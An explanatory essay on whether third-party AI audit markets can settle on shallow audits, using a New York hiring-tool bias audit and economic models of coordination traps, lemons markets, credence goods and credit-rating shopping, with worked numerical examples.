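# Can the market for third-party AI assurance get stuck at low quality?

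## What is third-party AI assurance, and what would it mean for the market to be stuck?

In third-party AI assurance, an outside organisation checks an AI system, or the company behind it, so that other people can rely on the result. Assurance includes auditing, testing and certification, and in the broad sense of the term it also includes work that the checked company pays for. The idea comes from older fields, in which accountants audit company accounts and laboratories test consumer products before they go on sale. The AI assurance trade is young, though the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) puts the number of companies in the British market at more than 524.

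AI companies have good reasons to keep model details, training data and security measures confidential, but outsiders are right to doubt a company that checks its own work. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publishing more information cannot remove this doubt alone, because many of the relevant facts are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. An auditor can see the secret material and publish only a conclusion, but the people who rely on that conclusion see very little of the work behind it. If they cannot tell careful audits from careless ones, the market might settle on careless ones, with buyers expecting little and auditors seeing no reason to offer more.

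### One audit from start to finish

For example, a vendor might build software that scores job applications and passes the best ones to a recruiter. It wants to sell the software to large employers, some of whom hire in New York City. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), the city's Local Law 144 bars employers from using such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public and candidates have received notice. The duty falls on the employer, but the vendor commissions an audit because audited software is easier to sell. The vendor is then the buyer of the assurance, and the audit firm is the provider.

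Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) describe how such an engagement can run in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*. They work at BABL AI, a firm that performs audits under the New York law. The auditor begins with a questionnaire or interviews to learn what the software does. The vendor then submits test results, a description of the data, and internal policies on bias. The auditor checks whether this evidence is true, for instance by reading communication logs or watching the vendor's staff repeat a calculation. The vendor may read the draft report to correct factual errors. Finally, the auditor publishes a verdict on each criterion and an overall opinion, and the software receives a certificate that records the outcome.

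The main figure in a New York audit is the impact ratio, which is the share of one group that the tool selects divided by the share it selects from the most-selected group. Suppose the tool passes 200 of 500 men and 190 of 500 women to the recruiter. The selection rates are 40% and 38%, so the impact ratio for women is 38/40, or 0.95. Analysts often treat anything under 0.8 as a warning sign, but Bogen (2025) cautions that such thresholds can lend artificial confidence in *Assessing AI*, a survey from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US non-profit.

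The number also depends on choices the law does not settle. For example, an auditor has to judge whether "selected" means invited to interview or hired. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also call for statistically significant results without specifying the statistical model, and don't say how much access the auditor needs. Creating test data requires at least the ability to send queries to the system. In practice, the vendor and the auditor have to agree on access themselves.

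The vendor now shows the report to employers. An employer did not pay for the report, had no say in its scope and cannot repeat the check, since the model and the data belong to the vendor. The employer is a relying party, meaning someone who acts on the result without having done the check. So are the city department that enforces the law, an insurer that covers the vendor, and the applicants, who may never see the report. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* likewise says that well-founded trust has to extend beyond the organisations that buy and deploy AI to governments and affected communities.

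Relying parties can also read too much into a report. Financial auditors call this the expectations gap, the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what the auditor set out to check. An applicant who hears that the tool "passed" may conclude that it is fair, when the auditor may have confirmed only that the 0.95 figure was calculated correctly.

### Audit, evaluation, certification and accreditation

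Assurance is the broadest term in use. The UK government describes it as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. Audit is a narrower term. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a general vocabulary for testing and certification from two international standards bodies, defines it as gathering relevant information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it meets specified requirements. Someone must set those requirements before the audit begins.

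Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or an organisation, whether or not those properties are compared with a requirement. Running 5,000 invented applications through the hiring software and recording the scores is a model evaluation. It becomes part of an audit when the auditor compares the scores with a requirement and gives an opinion.

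Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product, a process or an organisation meets the requirements. Accreditation is a formal statement by an oversight body that a certifier or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent. In Britain that oversight body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which by September 2025 was piloting accreditation for organisations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company organises its work on AI, so the hiring-tool vendor could hold one even if no outsider had ever tested its scoring model.

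Practitioners do not keep to these definitions. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 professionals and experts for *Going pro?*, a joint study by CDT and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute. Several interviewees with a background in fields such as finance wanted to reserve "audit" for work with a precise regulatory meaning, while others found the word useful with clients. The study applies "certification" to individual professionals, not products. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) limits "audit" to checks of the technology and calls the combination of technical and process checks "assurance". A customer who asks for "an AI audit" could therefore receive any of several different services, and two providers quoting for the job may be pricing different work.

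### Who counts as a third party

Everyone calls a vendor's test of its own software a first-party check, but people define second and third parties differently. ISO/IEC defines a second party as someone with a user's interest in the product, such as an employer who tries out the software before buying it, and a third party as someone who is independent of the vendor and has no such interest. These definitions don't depend on who signed a contract with whom.

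Groves and colleagues call a checker that has a contract with the company a second party and reserve "third-party" for reviewers with no such contract, though they admit that the line is often blurred. Bogen makes much the same distinction. The UK government uses "third-party" more widely, to include firms that sell their services to companies that lack the skills in-house. The audit firm in the hiring example is therefore a third party under the UK government's definition and a second party under Groves's and Bogen's.

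The wide sense suits a question about markets, because a checker with no contract usually has no paying customer. The narrow sense is still useful because, as Bogen points out, even an auditor with full control over the findings may soften them in the hope of future work.

Contracts also differ a good deal in how much influence they give the client over the findings. Bogen compares two audits of hiring tools. HireVue, which sold assessments based on video interviews, hired the audit company ORCAA. Readers had to accept a legal agreement before seeing the report, which contained no statement about how far HireVue had influenced the wording of the findings. Its competitor pymetrics worked with academics who made the contract, the audit protocol and the budget public. Pymetrics paid their university through a research grant before they delivered any results, and it had no right to edit or withhold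 findings except to protect proprietary information. Other scholars still criticised the arrangement for apparent conflicts of interest. Both companies paid outsiders for their audits, but readers have much stronger grounds for trusting the pymetrics audit.

### What depth means

An independent auditor can still miss serious faults. In a deep audit, the auditor has the access, time and skill to find them. A shallow audit, which consists of checking documents or running standard tests, would miss most of them.

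Lam and colleagues describe a risk that shows the difference. A hiring tool may split its list of candidates into pages, and recruiters may contact people on the first page far more often than the rest. In the earlier example, the software had an impact ratio of 0.95. If the women it passed tended to score a little lower than the men, many of them could land on page two. Recruiters might then contact 90 of the original 500 men and 45 of the 500 women. The contact rates would be 18% and 9%, giving a ratio of 0.5.

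| | Document review | Audit with access to model, staff and logs |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The vendor's own test results and policies | The same documents, plus the auditor's tests, interviews and usage records |
| Method | Check that the documents are complete and the arithmetic is right | Send test applications through the model, ask staff how recruiters use the list, count whom they contacted |
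| Result for women | 0.95 | 0.95 for passing the screen, 0.5 for hearing from a recruiter |

Nothing in the document review is false. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an abstraction error, in which the auditor is right about a component but wrong about the overall risk.

Auditors can have different levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they can send inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, and white-box access covers everything, including the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its training data. The level of access matters even for a narrow question like hiring bias, because a system can pass statistical tests on its outputs and still, as Bogen notes, reach its conclusions through unacceptable stereotypes.

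Lam and colleagues defend working from documents and build their own procedure on it. They argue that it works better for companies that run dozens or hundreds of algorithms, and that an auditor who did not run the tests can judge them with more detachment. They concede that direct testing may guard better against rubber-stamping. Their defence depends heavily on the auditor verifying the evidence. An auditor who skips that step is only reading the vendor's account of itself, but the finished report might look much the same.

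An auditor with access also needs the skill to know what to ask about. The practitioners whom Groves and colleagues interviewed named technical fluency, legal knowledge and risk management as the essential competencies, and thought it unlikely that one person would have all of them in depth. A provider that wants to sell deep audits must therefore assemble and train a team, and bear much of the cost before it knows whether anyone will pay extra for a deeper audit.

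### When is a market stuck?

An equilibrium is a state in which no one gains by changing behaviour alone, given what the others do. For example, if every shop on a high street shuts at five, residents learn not to come later, so a shopkeeper who stays open until eight gets no customers. A resident who goes at seven finds the shops closed. Each evening confirms what both already believed, so the early closing can persist even if nobody planned it and both would prefer evening shopping. Economists would call that a coordination trap, which is an equilibrium that is worse for the people in it than another one they could reach only by changing together. If most residents would rather be at home by five anyway, the early closing is not a trap.

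Saying that the AI assurance market is stuck at low quality makes three testable claims. The first is that shallow audits remain the norm for years, even as providers gain experience and standards mature. The second is that each side's behaviour confirms the other's expectations. Buyers pay only for shallow audits because they expect nothing better from a more expensive one, and providers build no expertise because they expect no one to pay for it. The third is that a better arrangement is feasible, meaning that providers could learn to do deep audits, companies could grant the access, and the benefits would exceed the cost.

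Poor quality alone does not show that the market is stuck, because a young market may still be improving. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on auditing AI systems, found that most of the audits it covered lacked an external, independent auditor and that over 66% were only concepts or proposals. These findings describe published research more than commercial practice, and the review attributes them to the field's youth. The UK government likewise calls the British market nascent and the quality of its services unclear. A market that later improves and one that never does would look the same in their early years, so only evidence over time can distinguish them.

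A shortage of skilled auditors can also make the market look stuck. British providers report trouble finding people with the full range of skills. If customers are already willing to pay for thorough audits and the only problem is a lack of trained auditors, then training more of them will raise quality without anyone having to change their expectations.

A light check may also be the right one. According to *U.S. Conformity Assessment System*, a guide to product standards, the rigour and independence of checks in American practice depend on the risk, because too much checking adds cost and delay while too little leaves buyers without confidence in the product. Suppose, for illustration, that a deep audit costs $40,000 more than a shallow one and catches 80% of serious faults instead of 20%, and that one tool in ten has such a fault. Across 100 tools, deep audits would cost an extra $4 million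 and catch six more faults, or about $667,000 for each. A missed fault is unlikely to do that much damage in software that only books interview times. It could in software that screens hundreds of thousands of applicants, but most of the loss would fall on the applicants, who have no part in choosing the audit. A vendor that counts only its own costs and benefits could therefore choose the shallow audit even where the deep one is worth its price.

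## How can buyers and providers hold each other at low quality?

Economists have studied a similar problem in job training since the 1980s. Workers have little reason to pay for training if employers offer no skilled jobs, and employers have little reason to create skilled jobs if they can't find skilled workers. This can last for years, even though both would earn more if they changed together. Buyers and providers of AI audits may be stuck in the same way, with providers seeing little reason to build expertise until buyers demand deep audits, and buyers seeing little reason to demand them until providers have the expertise.

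### The low-skill trap

David Finegold and David Soskice made the idea well known in a 1988 article on British training. As Sissons recounts in *The local low-skills equilibrium* (2020), they argued that most British enterprises had poorly trained managers and workers and produced low-quality goods and services. Employers therefore wanted few skills, the education system supplied few, and the lack of skilled people kept firms from moving into more advanced products. Finegold and Soskice called this a low-skills equilibrium and attributed it to "a self-reinforcing network of societal and state institutions".

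Finegold (1999), in *Creating Self-Sustaining, High Skill Ecosystems*, describes managers' choice of low-skill work as a rational response to their conditions, including short-term financial markets, hostile relations with unions and a shortage of skilled workers. A manager who trained staff for advanced work while those conditions lasted might well have lost money.

A low-skills equilibrium can also look healthy. Mac Flynn (2017), in *A Low Skills Equilibrium in Northern Ireland?*, points out that firms in one may be profitable and that employment is usually high, because employers want only the modest skills that workers have. If employers wanted more skill than workers had, they would complain about unfilled vacancies. An audit market could look healthy in the same way. Buyers would get their certificates on time, providers would have steady work, and no one would report a shortage of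 expertise because buyers wouldn't be looking for more of it.

*The low-skill, bad-job trap* (Snower, 1996) explains why individual firms and workers don't correct the problem themselves. When a firm opens a skilled vacancy, it improves every trained worker's chance of finding a good job, which makes training more worthwhile, but the firm receives only part of that benefit. Similarly, a worker who trains makes it easier for firms to fill skilled vacancies, but wages don't reflect the full benefit to firms. Each side therefore invests less than would be best for the two together.

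The same would be true of audits. When a company sets up secure access for outside testers, any provider that might serve it has more to gain from hiring specialists. Hiring specialists, in turn, makes such access more valuable to any company that might use that provider.

Timing adds to the problem, because each side may have to invest before it knows what the other will offer. In Stephen Redding's 1996 growth model, workers decide whether to train, and firms decide whether to invest in research and development, before they know whom they will work with. Stevens (2013), in *Human Capital and Competition*, compares several models of this kind and notes that in none of them can firms and workers make a contract about education in advance, so each side has to guess what the other will do. Similarly, an AI company may have to organise its records and build a secure testing environment before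 it knows how able its auditor will be, while the auditor has to recruit specialists before it knows how much access its clients will give.

In *The Low Skill Trap*, Burdett and Smith (2002) argue that an employer keeps part of what a trained worker adds, which weakens the worker's reason to train. But the employer's share also encourages it to create jobs, and better job prospects may restore the worker's incentive. They find that this happens only if firms and workers coordinate. Otherwise workers remain unskilled and have few opportunities.

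The parts of the theory correspond as follows:

| Labour market | Audit market |
|---|---|
| A worker pays for training | A provider hires and trains specialists |
| A firm creates a skilled job | A buyer prepares to give an auditor deep access |
| A trained worker finds only unskilled work | An expert provider receives only documents to check |
| A skilled vacancy stays empty | A prepared buyer gets a provider who cannot use the access |

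The comparison is limited because an employer benefits directly from a skilled worker's output, whereas much of an audit's value to the buyer depends on how relying parties judge it. If those parties ignore the difference between deep and shallow audits, the market behaves quite differently.

### Strategic complementarity

Around the same time, macroeconomists used similar reasoning to explain why economies might get stuck with high unemployment. In *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, Cooper and John (1988) showed that several of these explanations shared two features, spillovers and strategic complementarity.

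A spillover occurs when one party's action changes another's payoff. Strategic complementarity means that when others do more, the best response is to do more as well. A spillover can occur without strategic complementarity. For example, a company that publishes its safety research may benefit its competitors, but they may respond by doing less research of their own.

Cooper and John write the payoff to one party as V(eᵢ, e), where eᵢ is that party's own effort and e is the effort that everyone else chooses. Spillovers are positive if V rises when e rises. There is strategic complementarity if ∂²V/∂eᵢ∂e > 0, which means that a party gains more from slightly raising its own effort when others' effort is higher. When spillovers are positive and there are several equilibria, everyone prefers the one with the most effort. Cooper and John call being stuck at a worse equilibrium a "coordination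 failure", which is the coordination trap described earlier.

One of their examples, which simplifies a model by the economist Peter Diamond, is close to the audit market. People can produce a good at some cost, but they must trade it for someone else's before they can consume anything, and it perishes if they find no partner. The chance of finding one depends on how many other people have produced. Producing is worth the cost if everyone else does it, because a partner is then certain, but it is a waste if nobody else does. A buyer's preparation and a provider's expertise are like the two goods, since each is useless that year without a partner who has also invested.

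Strategic complementarity is necessary for this kind of trap, but Cooper and John stress that it isn't sufficient. Suppose each 10-percentage-point rise in the share of expert providers raises the share of prepared buyers by 5 points, and providers respond to buyers in the same proportion. If a training grant raises the expert share by 10 points, the buyer share rises by 5, which raises the expert share by another 2.5, which raises the buyer share by another 1.25, and so on. The expert share ends up about 13 points higher, which is more than the grant achieved directly. But because each round is smaller than the last, the shares level off, and the gains fade if the grant ends.

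A market like that has only one equilibrium, and if quality there is low, the cause is costs and benefits, not expectations. For two stable equilibria to exist, buyers and providers must react more strongly to each other. In Cooper and John's model, a party's effort must at some point rise at least one-for-one with the effort of others. In a market with two sides, this means that when providers raise quality and buyers respond, the buyers' response must, at some level of quality, lead providers to raise quality by at least as much as they first did.

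### A worked example

Suppose a market has many buyers and many providers, and each provider serves 20 buyers a year. A deep audit requires both sides to invest in advance. The buyer spends £150,000 preparing deep access before it meets a provider, and the provider spends £1.2 million a year on a team of specialists. If both have invested, the audit is deep. A deep audit is worth £250,000 more to the buyer than a shallow one, after the provider's fee, and earns the provider £100,000 more. If either side has not invested, the audit is shallow and neither gains anything extra. Buyers cannot identify providers with specialist teams beforehand, so chance determines whether they meet one.

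Let *s* be the share of providers with expertise and *d* the share of buyers who have prepared. A buyer who prepares has a chance *s* of gaining £250,000. In thousands of pounds, preparing pays if

250*s* > 150, which means *s* > 0.6.

A provider with expertise expects 20*d* prepared clients, each worth 100, so investing pays if

2,000*d* > 1,200, which means *d* > 0.6.

Both tipping points are 60%. A buyer needs more than 60% of providers to be experts, and a provider needs more than 60% of buyers to be prepared.

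| Share of the other side that has invested | Buyer's gain from preparing (£000) | Provider's gain from expertise (£000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −150 | −1,200 |
| 0.3 | −75 | −600 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 400 |
| 1 | 100 | 800 |

If every audit is shallow, a buyer who prepares alone loses £150,000 and a provider who trains alone loses £1.2 million, so neither will do it. If every audit is deep, a buyer who stops preparing saves £150,000 but gives up £250,000, so buyers keep preparing, and providers keep training for the same reason. Both outcomes are stable, but each buyer is £100,000 better off and each provider £800,000 better off when audits are deep. The market could also balance with 60% of buyers preparing and 60% of providers training, but the slightest change would send it towards all shallow or all deep audits.

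A minority of careful buyers is not enough to lift the market out of low quality. If *d* is 0.3, a provider who invests has six prepared clients. They bring in an extra £600,000, which is half the cost of the team, so the provider loses £600,000. The six clients have already paid for their preparation and would gain a total of £1.5 million from having an expert. The investment would therefore leave the provider and its clients £900,000 better off as a group, but the provider has no reason to make it. This example is a numerical illustration of Snower's point about workers and firms.

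The trap can persist even though real buyers and providers differ. Suppose preparation costs between £100,000 and £200,000, depending on the buyer, and expertise costs between £800,000 and £1.6 million, depending on the provider, with both costs spread evenly across their ranges. The tipping point moves from 60% to about 67%, but all-shallow and all-deep are both still stable.

#### Could prices or contracts solve it?

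Paying more for scarce expertise would give providers more reason to acquire it, but buyers less reason to prepare. In the example, a deep audit creates £350,000 of extra value, of which the provider gets £100,000. If the provider got £150,000 instead, it would need only 40% of buyers to be prepared. But the buyer's gain would fall to £200,000, and the buyer would then need 75% of providers to be experts. No division of the £350,000 helps a buyer who prepares when there are no experts, or an expert who has no prepared clients.

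Contracts made in advance are more promising, because a group of buyers might be able to finance a specialist team that one buyer could not. A deep audit is worth £350,000 to the buyer and provider together and costs the buyer £150,000 to prepare, which leaves £200,000 towards the provider's expertise. Six buyers could just cover the team's £1.2 million cost if they agreed in advance to use the same provider and give up all their gains. At the ordinary fee, it would take 12 buyers.

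A specialist provider could achieve something similar by seeking out buyers who have already prepared. If 30% of buyers in a market of 1,000 were prepared, those 300 companies would be enough to keep 15 specialists fully booked. The trap therefore depends on prepared buyers and expert providers failing to find one another. Finding one another will be harder if a provider with no expertise can advertise in the same words as an expert one.

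Even good contracts might not be enough. In Stevens's own model, firms and workers can agree on training, they bargain with full information, and workers can borrow easily, yet she finds that several stable equilibria are possible. The value of a given kind of training depends on how often people change jobs, and that depends on how everyone else trains. A single firm and worker can't change how everyone else trains through their own contract.

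#### Which equilibrium would the market reach?

The example allows two outcomes, and we can't yet tell which to expect. *Coordinating Business Cycles* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2025) resolves the same problem, in a model where firms want to coordinate their production, by using a global game. In a global game, each player has slightly different information about the state of the world and so can't be certain what the others will do. This uncertainty can reduce several possible equilibria to one.

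Roughly the same reasoning applies to audits. In a new market where nobody knows what the other side will do, everyone might put the chance of meeting a suitable partner at one half. A buyer who prepares for a deep audit would then expect to gain £125,000 but spend £150,000, and a provider who invests in expertise would expect to earn £1 million but spend £1.2 million. Both would choose shallow audits, even though both would do better if everyone chose deep ones. If preparation cost only £100,000 and expertise £800,000, both would choose deep audits despite the same uncertainty. Cutting the cost of deep audits could therefore matter a lot while a market is young, even if the market could still settle on either deep or shallow audits.

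### When shallow audits are the only equilibrium

The example assumed that a deep audit was worth £250,000 more to the buyer than a shallow one. Much of that value might come from relying parties, such as customers who buy more readily or insurers who charge less. Suppose instead that relying parties trust all certificates equally because they cannot tell them apart, and that the buyer wanted a deep audit only to earn more of their trust.

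Preparation now earns nothing, and a buyer who prepares loses £150,000 even if every provider is an expert. No value of *s* makes preparing worthwhile, so buyers have no tipping point. Providers can expect no prepared clients, so expertise loses them £1.2 million a year. The only equilibrium is then all-shallow, the single low outcome.

Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. A buyer may value a deep audit for its own sake, since it can reveal faults before they become expensive. If relying parties cared less about depth and the buyer's benefit fell from £250,000 to £200,000, the tipping point for buyers would rise from 60% to 75%. At a benefit of £160,000 it would be about 94%, and below £150,000 the deep equilibrium would disappear. A gradual loss of interest in the quality of certificates could therefore have little visible effect for some time and then end deep auditing in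 a market where it had been normal.

A coordination trap and a single low outcome look the same from outside, because in both, buyers ask for little and providers offer little. But if a buyer knew that its provider was an expert, it would prepare in a coordination trap and would not bother in a single low outcome.

#### Why the remedies differ

A temporary push can end a coordination trap if it is large enough and lasts until buyers respond. Suppose a government pays for training until 70% of providers are experts. A buyer can then expect to gain £25,000 by preparing, so buyers begin to prepare. Once more than 60% of them have done so, providers can pay for expertise out of their own earnings, and the government can stop paying. If it had trained only 50% of providers, buyers would still have expected to lose £25,000 by preparing, so they would not have prepared, however long the programme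 ran. When the funding ended, the new experts would have had no use for their skills.

A guarantee could be cheaper. A funder might promise to cover any loss a provider makes by investing in expertise. If buyers believed that providers would then invest, they would prepare, and the funder might pay nothing. But if only 30% of buyers prepared, the funder would owe each provider £600,000 a year.

Neither measure works when low quality is the only equilibrium. Even if the government turned every provider into an expert, buyers would still lose money by preparing. The guarantee would cost £1.2 million per provider every year, for teams with no deep audits to do. Deeper audits have to become and remain worth more to buyers, either because relying parties learn to recognise them or because a rule requires them. A trade association might organise the move out of a coordination trap, because buyers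 and providers both gain from leaving it. When low quality is the only equilibrium, the gains from deeper audits go mainly to relying parties, and buyers may resist paying for them.

The literature on skills is less optimistic about changing only one side. Finegold and Soskice thought that changing one institution without the others would produce only small long-term shifts. For example, a firm that recruited better-educated workers would waste much of their ability unless it also changed its management, job design and promotion system. Mac Flynn argues that raising only the supply of skills could produce a surplus of skilled workers, while raising only demand could produce a shortage. A one-sided push can succeed in the worked example, but only two things have to change there. An actual audit market may also need agreed standards, legal protection for confidential material and insurers who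 read the reports. The case for relying on training grants gets weaker as more of these things have to change together.

### Evidence and objections

The theory of low-skill traps is stronger than the evidence for them. In *The Long Tail of Low Skills in Wales and the UK*, Sloane, O'Leary and Watson (2018) reject the idea as an account of the British economy. They criticise Finegold and Soskice for treating the low-skills equilibrium as self-evident and presenting no evidence for it. Using data largely from the early 2000s, they find that Britain's share of low-skilled jobs was broadly similar to that of other industrialised countries, and that British companies, if anything, trained more than companies in many of those countries.

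These comparisons seriously weaken the claim that Britain was unusual. They are weaker evidence on whether low-skill traps exist, since several countries could be in one at once, and Britain could have left one after 1988. Sloane and colleagues question whether the conditions that Finegold and Soskice described still applied. They are also rightly cautious about a well-known 2003 study of employers by Rob Wilson and Terence Hogarth, which covered only ten organisations in food and drink and ten in business hotels, all in the English Midlands.

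Sissons is more sympathetic but thinks the concept has become fuzzy. Researchers often use "low-skills equilibrium" as a label for places with many low-paid jobs, without showing how employers and workers keep each other there. They also tend to rank places against one another, so a town can improve a lot and still appear stuck if other towns improve too.

Another objection is that the idea is too static. Wilson and Hogarth preferred the term low-skill "trajectory", because firms respond to opportunities and occupy many positions between low and high skill. Sissons replies that Finegold and Soskice described a set of conditions that made a radical shift unlikely, not a complete standstill. The reply is fair, but it makes the thesis harder to test. If a trap is compatible with gradual improvement, its proponents need to say how much improvement would count as evidence against it.

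Mac Flynn's study of Northern Ireland shows how difficult a proper test is. In 2016, 16% of people there aged 16 to 64 lacked even a level 1 vocational qualification or its equivalent, compared with 8% in the UK as a whole. He found that workers' skills nevertheless matched firms' needs well, and that both sides were less inclined to raise skill levels than their counterparts elsewhere in the EU. He also found some evidence that the pattern reinforced itself. But a match between low supply and low demand doesn't show that each keeps the other low, since both might have a common cause, such as a weak local economy. Mac Flynn argues that researchers have to establish why each side behaves as it does. Interviews are the obvious method, but he notes that initial response rates in some earlier studies were under 10%.

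The theory also has a weakness. Stevens observes that economists have often found several equilibria without checking whether each is stable. In models where people make a yes-or-no choice, such as Redding's, the high and low equilibria are both stable. But in Snower's model, and in a version of Burdett and Smith's where workers can choose any amount of training, she finds that the low-skill equilibrium is unstable, so a small disturbance would move the economy away from it.

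The worked example has the yes-or-no form, because a provider either pays for a whole team or has no expertise. This is partly justified, since one person is unlikely to have all the skills that a deep audit needs, and half a team may be of little use. But a provider might still grow in steps, for instance by learning to audit hiring software thoroughly before moving on to medical software. If each step paid for itself, providers could leave the shallow equilibrium without coordination.

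Current descriptions of the AI assurance market include some of the conditions for a trap. The UK government judged in 2024 that supply and demand were both below their potential, but for different reasons. Customers did not understand the risks of AI or the value of assurance, while providers lacked quality infrastructure and information about new models. Imperial College London found a similar pattern in defence and security, where skills gaps were among the limits on supply and confusion about what was on offer was among the limits on demand. If these causes are really separate, better information for customers and more training for auditors would each help on its own, and the market would not be in a trap.

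Partnership on AI reports that demand for independent assurance does not reflect its value and that assurers often cannot get access to the systems and documents they need. Expert providers would have trouble getting access if most buyers had not prepared, but also if companies were protecting their secrets or saw no commercial benefit in a deeper audit. More expert auditors would be enough to change companies' minds only if companies hold back because they expect little from the auditor.

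## Why can buyers not tell a deep audit from a shallow one, and can reputation help?

Providers will keep offering deep audits only if somebody notices the depth and rewards it. The company that commissions an audit often has a fair idea afterwards of how thorough it was, because its own staff answered the auditor's questions and granted access. But it knows much less when choosing a provider, and relying parties have only the report to go by.

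### The market for lemons

The standard account of hidden quality, Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), uses the example of used cars. Owners learn whether their cars are good or "lemons", but buyers cannot tell, so both kinds sell at the same price. Many owners of good cars keep them because they would get less than the cars are worth. The cars left on the market are then worse on average, which lowers the price again.

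In Akerlof's numerical example, owners' valuations of their cars are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and buyers value each car at one and a half times what its owner does. At a price of 1, only owners who value their cars below 1 will sell. Those cars are worth 0.5 on average to their owners and 0.75 to buyers, so nobody will pay 1. The same thing happens at every other price, so no cars are sold, even though buyers value them more than their owners do.

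The reasoning applies to audits if relying parties judge every report by the average. Suppose five providers do the same number of audits at different depths, which cost them £20,000, £40,000, £60,000, £80,000 and £100,000 per audit. If relying parties could see the depth, each audit would bring the client extra business worth 25% more than the audit cost to carry out. Because they can't, every report brings in the average of these amounts.

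| Providers in the market, by cost per audit (£000) | Average cost | Most a client will pay | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 75 | 80 and 100 |
| 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| 20, 40 | 30 | 37.5 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 | 25 | Nobody |

Only the shallowest audit remains, even though all five were worth more than they cost. If audits were worth 50% more than their cost, the collapse would stop partway, with the two deepest providers leaving and the £60,000 provider just breaking even.

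A provider, unlike a used car, can change its quality. The £100,000 provider might stay in business and start doing £20,000 audits, and it would then have little reason to improve again. In a market of 50 equal providers, one that made its audits £50,000 more valuable would raise the average value by only £1,000. Akerlof noted that the returns to good quality in such markets go mainly to the whole group of sellers. This argument is weaker for clients that want a deep audit for their own use.

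Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names and licences. A guarantee could let buyers tell deep auditors from shallow ones. In the hiring-tool example, one tool in ten had a serious fault, and deep audits caught 80% of such faults while shallow ones caught 20%. A deep auditor would miss a fault in 2 of every 100 tools, and a shallow one in 8. If both promised to pay £1 million for every fault they missed, the promise would cost the deep auditor £20,000 per audit on average and the shallow one £80,000. But the guarantee works only if someone later discovers the missed faults.

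### What a clean report means

A car buyer usually discovers a lemon after a few months of driving. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) surveys a kind of purchase that is harder to judge, called a credence good, where the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs. A driver whose car runs again can't tell whether it needed a new engine or only some oil. The paper cites a Swiss study in which ordinary people were a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations.

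In their model, experts behave honestly if customers can verify what work the expert did, or if the law makes the expert liable for doing too little. This result also requires that customers have similar needs and find it too costly to go elsewhere after the diagnosis. With neither safeguard, the expert always does the cheap job, even for customers who need the expensive one. Customers expect this and buy only if the cheap job alone is worth the price. Parties who rely on an audit lack both safeguards if they can't inspect the auditor's working papers and have no legal claim against the auditor.

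Audits can be even harder to judge than repairs. The driver in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model notices an inadequate repair because the car won't start, but a company with a biased hiring tool may notice nothing. The model also leaves out experts who put too little effort into the diagnosis, which is the main worry with an auditor. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and colleagues, mentions a second definition of credence goods that fits audits better. It covers goods whose quality is expensive to judge even after purchase, such as dolphin-safe tuna.

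A clean report can mean that the tool is safe or that the auditor didn't look hard. With the same figures as before and no false alarms, 92% of deep audits and 98% of shallow ones end in a clean report. After a clean deep audit, the chance that the tool still has a serious fault is 2/92, or about 2%. After a clean shallow audit, it is 8/98, or about 8%, not much lower than the 10% for an unaudited tool.

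A provider's record gives buyers only limited help in judging how deep its audits are. A provider that does 20 deep audits in a year has a 19% chance of finding no serious faults, while one that does 20 shallow audits has a 67% chance. A year of clean reports is therefore some evidence of shallow work, but the provider may have had clients with no serious faults to find.

### Shopping for a favourable verdict

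An auditor who finds a fault may still lose the job to one who doesn't. Credit-rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, have the same problem because the borrower usually pays for the rating.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models the market for credit ratings. An agency sets a fee, examines an investment and shows the proposed rating to the issuer, who pays only if it wants the rating published. An issuer has no use for a bad rating, so the agency earns its fee only by giving a good one. Some investors understand this and discount the ratings, but others take them at face value.

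The agency will avoid inflating a rating only if it expects lying to cost more than the fee. Suppose its private analysis, which is right 90% of the time, indicates that an investment is bad. Bad investments default 20% of the time, and good ones never do. If the agency gives a good rating anyway, there is an 18% chance (0.9 × 0.2) that the investment will default and investors will discover the lie. They will then ignore the agency's ratings. If its future profits are worth $5 million, lying costs it $900,000 on average, so it will inflate the rating for any fee above that.

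Competition can make the problem worse. Under a broad range of assumptions, Bolton and colleagues find that a market with two rating agencies is less efficient than a market with one, because issuers can collect ratings from both and publish only the favourable ones. They also expect ratings to be more inflated in boom years, when investors are more trusting and defaults are rarer.

Shopping for a clean audit does harm even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a tool has a serious fault and each deep audit has an independent 20% chance of missing it. A vendor that commissions one audit has a 20% chance of a clean report. If it can commission up to three and publish only a clean one, the chance rises to 49%.

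In the ratings model, making issuers pay in advance removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings but doesn't stop issuers from hiding bad ones. Bolton and colleagues therefore recommend also requiring publication of every rating an issuer requests. They add that an agency with a guaranteed fee may work less carefully, so someone may have to oversee its methods.

AI companies have plenty of room to shop around for auditors. According to Brundage and colleagues, auditors usually get access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. Developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments.

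#### Evidence from bond ratings

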